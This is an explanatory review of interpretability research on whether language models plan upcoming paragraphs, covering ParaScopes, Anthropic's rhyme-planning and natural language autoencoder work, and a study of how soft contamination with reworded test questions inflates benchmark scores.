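*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* describes the same work more favourably. It emphasises in its abstract that the results consistently beat the control, and calls them a proof of concept that simple classifiers can infer genre from a language model. The two accounts are compatible, since a probe can detect genre reliably from superficial clues. The abstract's description of the work as a first step towards a "predictive framework" is harder to support, because the probes classified text that the model had already processed. Their scores therefore don't show whether the model's activations contain information about the text it will generate next.

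### Finding the boundaries between passages

To summarise a long output as a chain, a researcher has to know where each part ends. In the second experiment, the team generated texts with several paragraphs, such as recipes, and looked at attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The patterns changed visibly at paragraph breaks. Some layers moved information between paragraphs, while others mostly worked within them. The team looked at only about two texts and said a larger study would be useful. The post is unclear about what the published heatmaps show, since a caption describes them as similarities between token representations, which are different from attention weights.

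In the third experiment, the team turned this into an algorithm for splitting text. It computes the cosine similarity between token activations at a chosen layer and starts a new chunk when the similarity falls below a threshold, and it can run while the model is still generating text. The team found that the chunks made sense, but that the right threshold depends on how broad the chunks should be, since a recipe could count as one chunk or several. The result is promising, but the team saw room for improvement and gave no accuracy figure, which makes it hard to compare with simpler methods such as splitting at line breaks.

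### Predicting vectors for future text

The team attempted prediction only in the last two experiments. In the fourth, they took 100 tokens of text from the Pile and had Mistral write 20 more. They then trained predictors to use the activations for the first 100 tokens to predict either the activations at the 120th token or a combined vector for the new passage. They tested simple neural networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models, with five ways of compressing the input, including taking the average or the maximum.

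The results were disappointing in every version. The team used a heatmap to compare each predicted vector with all the real ones. Good predictions would form a bright diagonal, because each would match its own target best. Instead, the team mostly saw horizontal stripes, which meant the predictors gave nearly the same output for every input.

A likely cause is the way such predictors learn. One of the team's measures was mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and target. When the input leaves many continuations possible, a predictor gets the lowest error by predicting their average. If the input contains little useful information, that average will be almost the same for every text. Each example also had only one sampled continuation, although Mistral could have generated many others.

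For the fifth experiment, the team replaced the token activations with sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent the meaning of a whole passage. A single-layer network produced a faint diagonal in the heatmap, so its predictions matched the right targets slightly better than the wrong ones. Adding layers reduced the error but left only horizontal stripes. The team found this strange and concluded that heatmaps might be unreliable for evaluating predictions. The error could equally be the misleading measure, since a network can lower it by moving all its predictions closer to the average. A clearer test would count how often a prediction is closer to its own target than to the others. Even a strong result would have revealed less about Mistral's internal state, because the embeddings came from another model.

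Looking back, the team divided the problem into finding ways to represent a paragraph and to get from present activations to future paragraphs. They thought they might have put too much effort into representation and too little into prediction. Three of the five experiments only analyse existing text, which supports this view. The second step of Pochinkov's agenda, a regression from the last token of a prompt to the theme of the next section, would have tested prediction more directly, but it isn't among the five. The team also felt they had rushed into running more experiments when they should have spent longer deciding which to run. Pochinkov later continued the work with a group of SPAR mentees.

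## Reading the next paragraph from activations, and a study of benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Pochinkov's AI Safety Camp team had trained predictors that mostly gave the same output for every text. Pochinkov's next method needed no trained predictor, because it used the language model itself to decode the activations. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) copied one token's activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue from there. If the continuation resembles the paragraph that the model originally wrote, the copied activations must have held information about that paragraph.

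### Copying a paragraph break

The copied token was the double newline, a single token that makes the blank line between two paragraphs and comes before any of the second paragraph's text. The model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and the prompts asked it to write about one topic and then another. There were 20 pairs of topics and 50 texts for each pair.

Pochinkov and colleagues first used these 1,000 texts to check the camp team's observation that attention patterns change at paragraph breaks. On average, tokens drew almost entirely on earlier tokens in their own paragraph. Over the first 18 of Gemma's 42 layers, the attention layers' outputs became more similar within a paragraph and less similar between paragraphs. This difference shrank from about layer 30 onward.

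They then saved the newline's activations at every layer and wrote them over those of a double newline in a prompt with no other text. To compare the paragraph Gemma then wrote with the original, they turned both into sentence embeddings and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The average distance was 0.973 when Gemma wrote from an empty prompt and 0.214 when it wrote with the copied activations.

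Part of that improvement is trivial, because copying the final layer also copies the model's prediction of the next token, and a paragraph about volcanoes may well begin with the word "Volcanoes". Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also tried adding the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph to the empty prompt, which reduced the distance to 0.616 and 0.303 respectively. The copied activations still did better than two revealed tokens, by a margin far too large to be chance, but those two tokens supplied most of the same information.

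Longer topic names gave worse results in a few dozen informal trials. When the original paragraph was about alternative energy storage, the copied activations led to paragraphs about alternative energy sources. When it was about recent findings in astrophysics, all three continuations shown in the paper were about artificial intelligence and kept only the idea of recent progress. The prompt had also named the second topic in advance, so Gemma only had to retrieve it at the paragraph break, rather than generate a new one.

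### ParaScopes and a testable definition of planning

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, moved from pairs of unrelated topics to ordinary documents. They also proposed that a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if its activations contain decodable information about content at that scale before the model generates it. This definition, which they call the Decodability Hypothesis, avoids the question of whether a model plans as a person does.

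A Residual Stream Decoder is any method that reconstructs future text from the current residual stream better than chance. It needs a way to select activations, turn them into a prediction, and measure how well the prediction matches the real text. A ParaScope is a Residual Stream Decoder for the next paragraph or section.

Pochinkov separates explicit from implicit steering. In explicit steering, the model represents some later state of the text and should still head towards it if a researcher disturbs the writing partway through. In implicit steering, the model follows learned patterns from one step to the next and may end up somewhere else after a disturbance. A ParaScope could decode upcoming text in both cases, so its success doesn't show which kind of steering the model uses. Pochinkov thought their results gave weak evidence of explicit planning and relatively strong evidence of implicit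 steering.

For the main tests, Pochinkov and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. They had another model turn a million extracts from educational web pages into writing requests, each specifying a type of document, a title, a rough list of topics and a length. Llama's responses contained about 10 million paragraphs. Using Llama's own writing matters because a model's activations may contain little information about how a human author would have continued.

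They tested two kinds of ParaScope:

1. The Continuation method repeats the 2024 procedure. It copies the residual stream at a double newline into an empty prompt and lets Llama write up to 128 tokens. It requires no training.
2. The second method uses SONAR, a text autoencoder. SONAR's encoder compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from the updates that Llama's layers add to the residual stream.

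The second method first rescales each input number *r*ⱼ by its mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights *W*:

r̃ⱼ = (rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

ŝ = W r̃

The SONAR decoder then writes out the predicted vector ŝ as a paragraph.

### How much of the next paragraph they recovered

The table compares each method's paragraphs with the originals. Cosine similarity here compares text embeddings, and BLEURT is a learned measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning. Higher scores are better for both.

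| Source of the new paragraph | Cosine similarity | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt (blind baseline) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Continuation method | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SONAR map | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Regeneration with the full context | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Llama scores only 0.82 even with the full context, because it writes a different paragraph each time. Encoding and decoding the original paragraph with SONAR gives 0.94, so SONAR itself loses little.

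Pochinkov and colleagues describe both methods as comparable to revealing five tokens. That description fits the SONAR map better than the Continuation method, which fell further behind when they used a different embedding model (0.33 against 0.44 for five tokens). Five tokens can also reveal very little. In one of Pochinkov's examples, a heading for an organic one-pot pumpkin soup, they show only that a simple recipe is coming. The scores may also depend too much on how a paragraph opens, because embedding models tend to give extra weight to the first few tokens.

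Pochinkov and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini grade the paragraphs against a rubric. The SONAR map produced a paragraph in the same field or a related one, such as archaeology for history, 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the Continuation method, 51% for ten revealed tokens and 4% for the blind baseline. For basic shared details, the SONAR map scored 57% and Continuation 52%. When the rubric also required some supporting facts, the SONAR map scored 3% and Continuation 15%, compared with 17% for five revealed tokens and 79% for full regeneration.

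The SONAR map's paragraphs therefore usually have the right subject but the wrong details, while the Continuation method's tend to be either completely wrong or quite close. The SONAR map may have predicted an average of the likely answers, as the camp team's predictors probably did, and the average of the vectors for several paragraphs about soup may decode into a vague paragraph. The SONAR map's paragraphs were also less coherent than the Continuation method's.

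Pochinkov and colleagues then tried to predict an outline of the whole document from the activations at the newline after the prompt, with weak results. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time, and shared at least minimal details only 24% of the time. The subject matches are weak evidence that the activations contained a plan, because the prompt had just given Llama the title and topics. An outline could match on subject if the activations recorded only the request.

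### Which layers matter, and when

The layer test used a prompt that asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. Pochinkov and colleagues saved the activations at the paragraph break for each version. They then combined the lower layers' activations from one version with the upper layers' activations from the other, and varied the layer where the two sets met to see where the subject of the new paragraph switched.

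Layers 0 to 25 of the model's 42 made little difference. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, changing the similarity scores by 0.15 to 0.25. The scores jumped by about another 0.1 at the output, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to the model being given its first word. The test used only this one pair of topics.

For the timing test, they applied the Continuation method to every token within ten positions of the paragraph break. They used Gemma 2 9B again, because Llama merges a full stop and the double newline into one token. In one text, Gemma wrote about blockchain and then about ancient Mayan architecture. The table gives the similarity between the continuations and each of the two original paragraphs.

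| Position of the copied token | Blockchain | Mayan architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Before the double newline | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| At the double newline | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| After the double newline | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

Across 20 pairs of topics, average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the newline, 0.48 at the newline and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that Gemma is "relatively myopic" and plans a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

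I would put less weight on the low score before the newline than on the jump, because the Continuation method makes the model write whatever comes next. In the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, it continues writing about blockchain.

Those activations could already contain information about the second topic even if it doesn't appear in the continuation. The high score after the newline also comes only partly from anticipating later text, because by then Gemma has begun writing about the second topic.

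### Whether decoding shows planning

Pochinkov and colleagues name two problems with their definition. A complex enough probe could infer a plan that the model doesn't have, and a failed probe doesn't prove that there is no plan. The first problem doesn't apply to the Continuation method, which has no trained probe. The SONAR map is trained, but it is only linear, and a larger nonlinear network did no better (0.50, against 0.51 for the linear map, on the second embedding model).

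But even a linear map can exploit correlations. Neighbouring paragraphs in a document usually share a subject, so activations that only summarise the text so far would help predict the next paragraph. The blind baseline can't rule this out because it has no access to that text. A stronger control would predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the preceding text alone, then check whether adding Llama's activations improves the prediction.

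In the Continuation method, the copied activations give the new paragraph its subject, since the prompt contains nothing else. But when Llama writes normally, it can also use every earlier token, so it might write the same paragraph without the information at the newline. Pochinkov and colleagues leave this question to future work, along with whether larger models plan differently.

Anthropic's work on poetry has stronger causal evidence, but for a narrower kind of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Haiku already represented possible rhymes for the second line, including "rabbit", at the end of the first. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the second line ended in "habit" when the researchers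 suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares this implicit planning across several language models and describes circuits similar to Haiku's.

Planning is easier to test in rhyming text, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck, and a researcher can identify the planned word and remove it. A paragraph has no single word like this. ParaScopes cover a much wider range of text, but they give less certainty about what information the model uses.

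Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, come closer to combining the two. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If *V* is the first model, *R* the second and *h* the activation, training reduces the average of

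‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The SONAR map is trained on the next paragraph, so it can learn to use any clue that predicts future text. The autoencoders are trained only to produce descriptions that help to recover the activation. They read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, within the range where the effect was largest in Pochinkov's layer test.

For the same couplet, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, had planned by the newline to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation at the newline. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

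A second experiment is some evidence against the explanation that such an edit just makes the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. The prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and Claude almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't name an odd number.

The descriptions also contain invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than specific claims, much as the SONAR map is better at subjects than details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as needing too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Pochinkov wanted a tool for watching models as they write, and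 a linear map would need far less compute.

### Soft contamination of benchmarks

Pochinkov's pruning experiments relied on test scores to show which abilities a model had kept. In 2026 Pochinkov worked on *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, a study by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues of how far such scores can mislead when training data contains reworded versions of test questions. Nandi Schoots, Pochinkov's collaborator on selective pruning, supervised the project with Gavin Leech. Pochinkov produced worked answers for one benchmark, fine-tuned and evaluated models on two, and checked the data.

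Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of words. This misses semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words. The study calls their presence in training data soft contamination. In an example from a later version, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), the test problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains one that does this with a different technique.

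To measure how common this is, Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They embedded 1% of its pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, searched for the closest matches to each test question, and had a Gemini model judge whether the top 100 were duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 77.5% of problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. The later version of the paper reports 75.9% for CodeForces after a second check for false positives. The MBPP result is less surprising because its problems include common beginner exercises, such as flattening a list.

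They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark Olmo's developers had used to evaluate the model. The copies were in the data for the last stage of training, when Olmo's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries, so it was well suited to testing the effect of adding duplicates.

In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Olmo on copies or reworded versions of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the half used for training and then on the other half. The MuSR results are for the most heavily altered mysteries, and the ZebraLogic results are for the paraphrased puzzles.

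| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

In Pochinkov's part of the work, Olmo improved by about 21 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen, but hardly changed on True Detective, another benchmark of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, an improvement that extends only to similar questions in the same benchmark. Training on ordinary data that only resembled the mysteries barely helped.

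Olmo also trained on worked answers from a stronger model, so it may partly have learned a good procedure for MuSR's kind of puzzle. Better worked answers did produce larger gains. The other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Rewording made the ZebraLogic puzzles almost useless as training data. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a gain that isn't shallow by the study's definition.

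A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For a typical MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore mixed 500 altered mysteries, four for each of 125 MuSR problems, into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Olmo scored 66.4% on those problems and 54.4% on the unseen ones, compared with 50.0% after clean training. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, did not improve on unseen problems.

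The later version repeats the experiment with more samples and finds clearer effects. Training on contaminated data raised scores on unseen murder mysteries by 11.4 points in Olmo, 9.9 in Qwen3 and 11.4 in Qwen3.5, compared with training on clean data. The amount of contamination is realistic for simple Python exercises, but not obviously for murder mysteries, which had no natural duplicates in Olmo's data. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge that duplicates scattered through pretraining may have a different effect.

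*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that small models pretrained on exact copies of a mathematics test improved through memorization, not generalization. The realistic experiment on Olmo is consistent with this, since accuracy on unseen mysteries was 51.2% after training with exact copies and 51.0% after clean training. Only reworded mysteries raised Olmo's accuracy on unseen ones. In the two Qwen models, however, exact copies raised scores on unseen problems about as much as reworded ones did.

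Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using the study to dismiss AI progress. They conclude that benchmark gains combine real improvements with the effects of contamination, and they don't estimate the share of each. They also note that developers may reasonably want the training data to cover every common task, in which case doing well on familiar kinds of problem is part of the aim.
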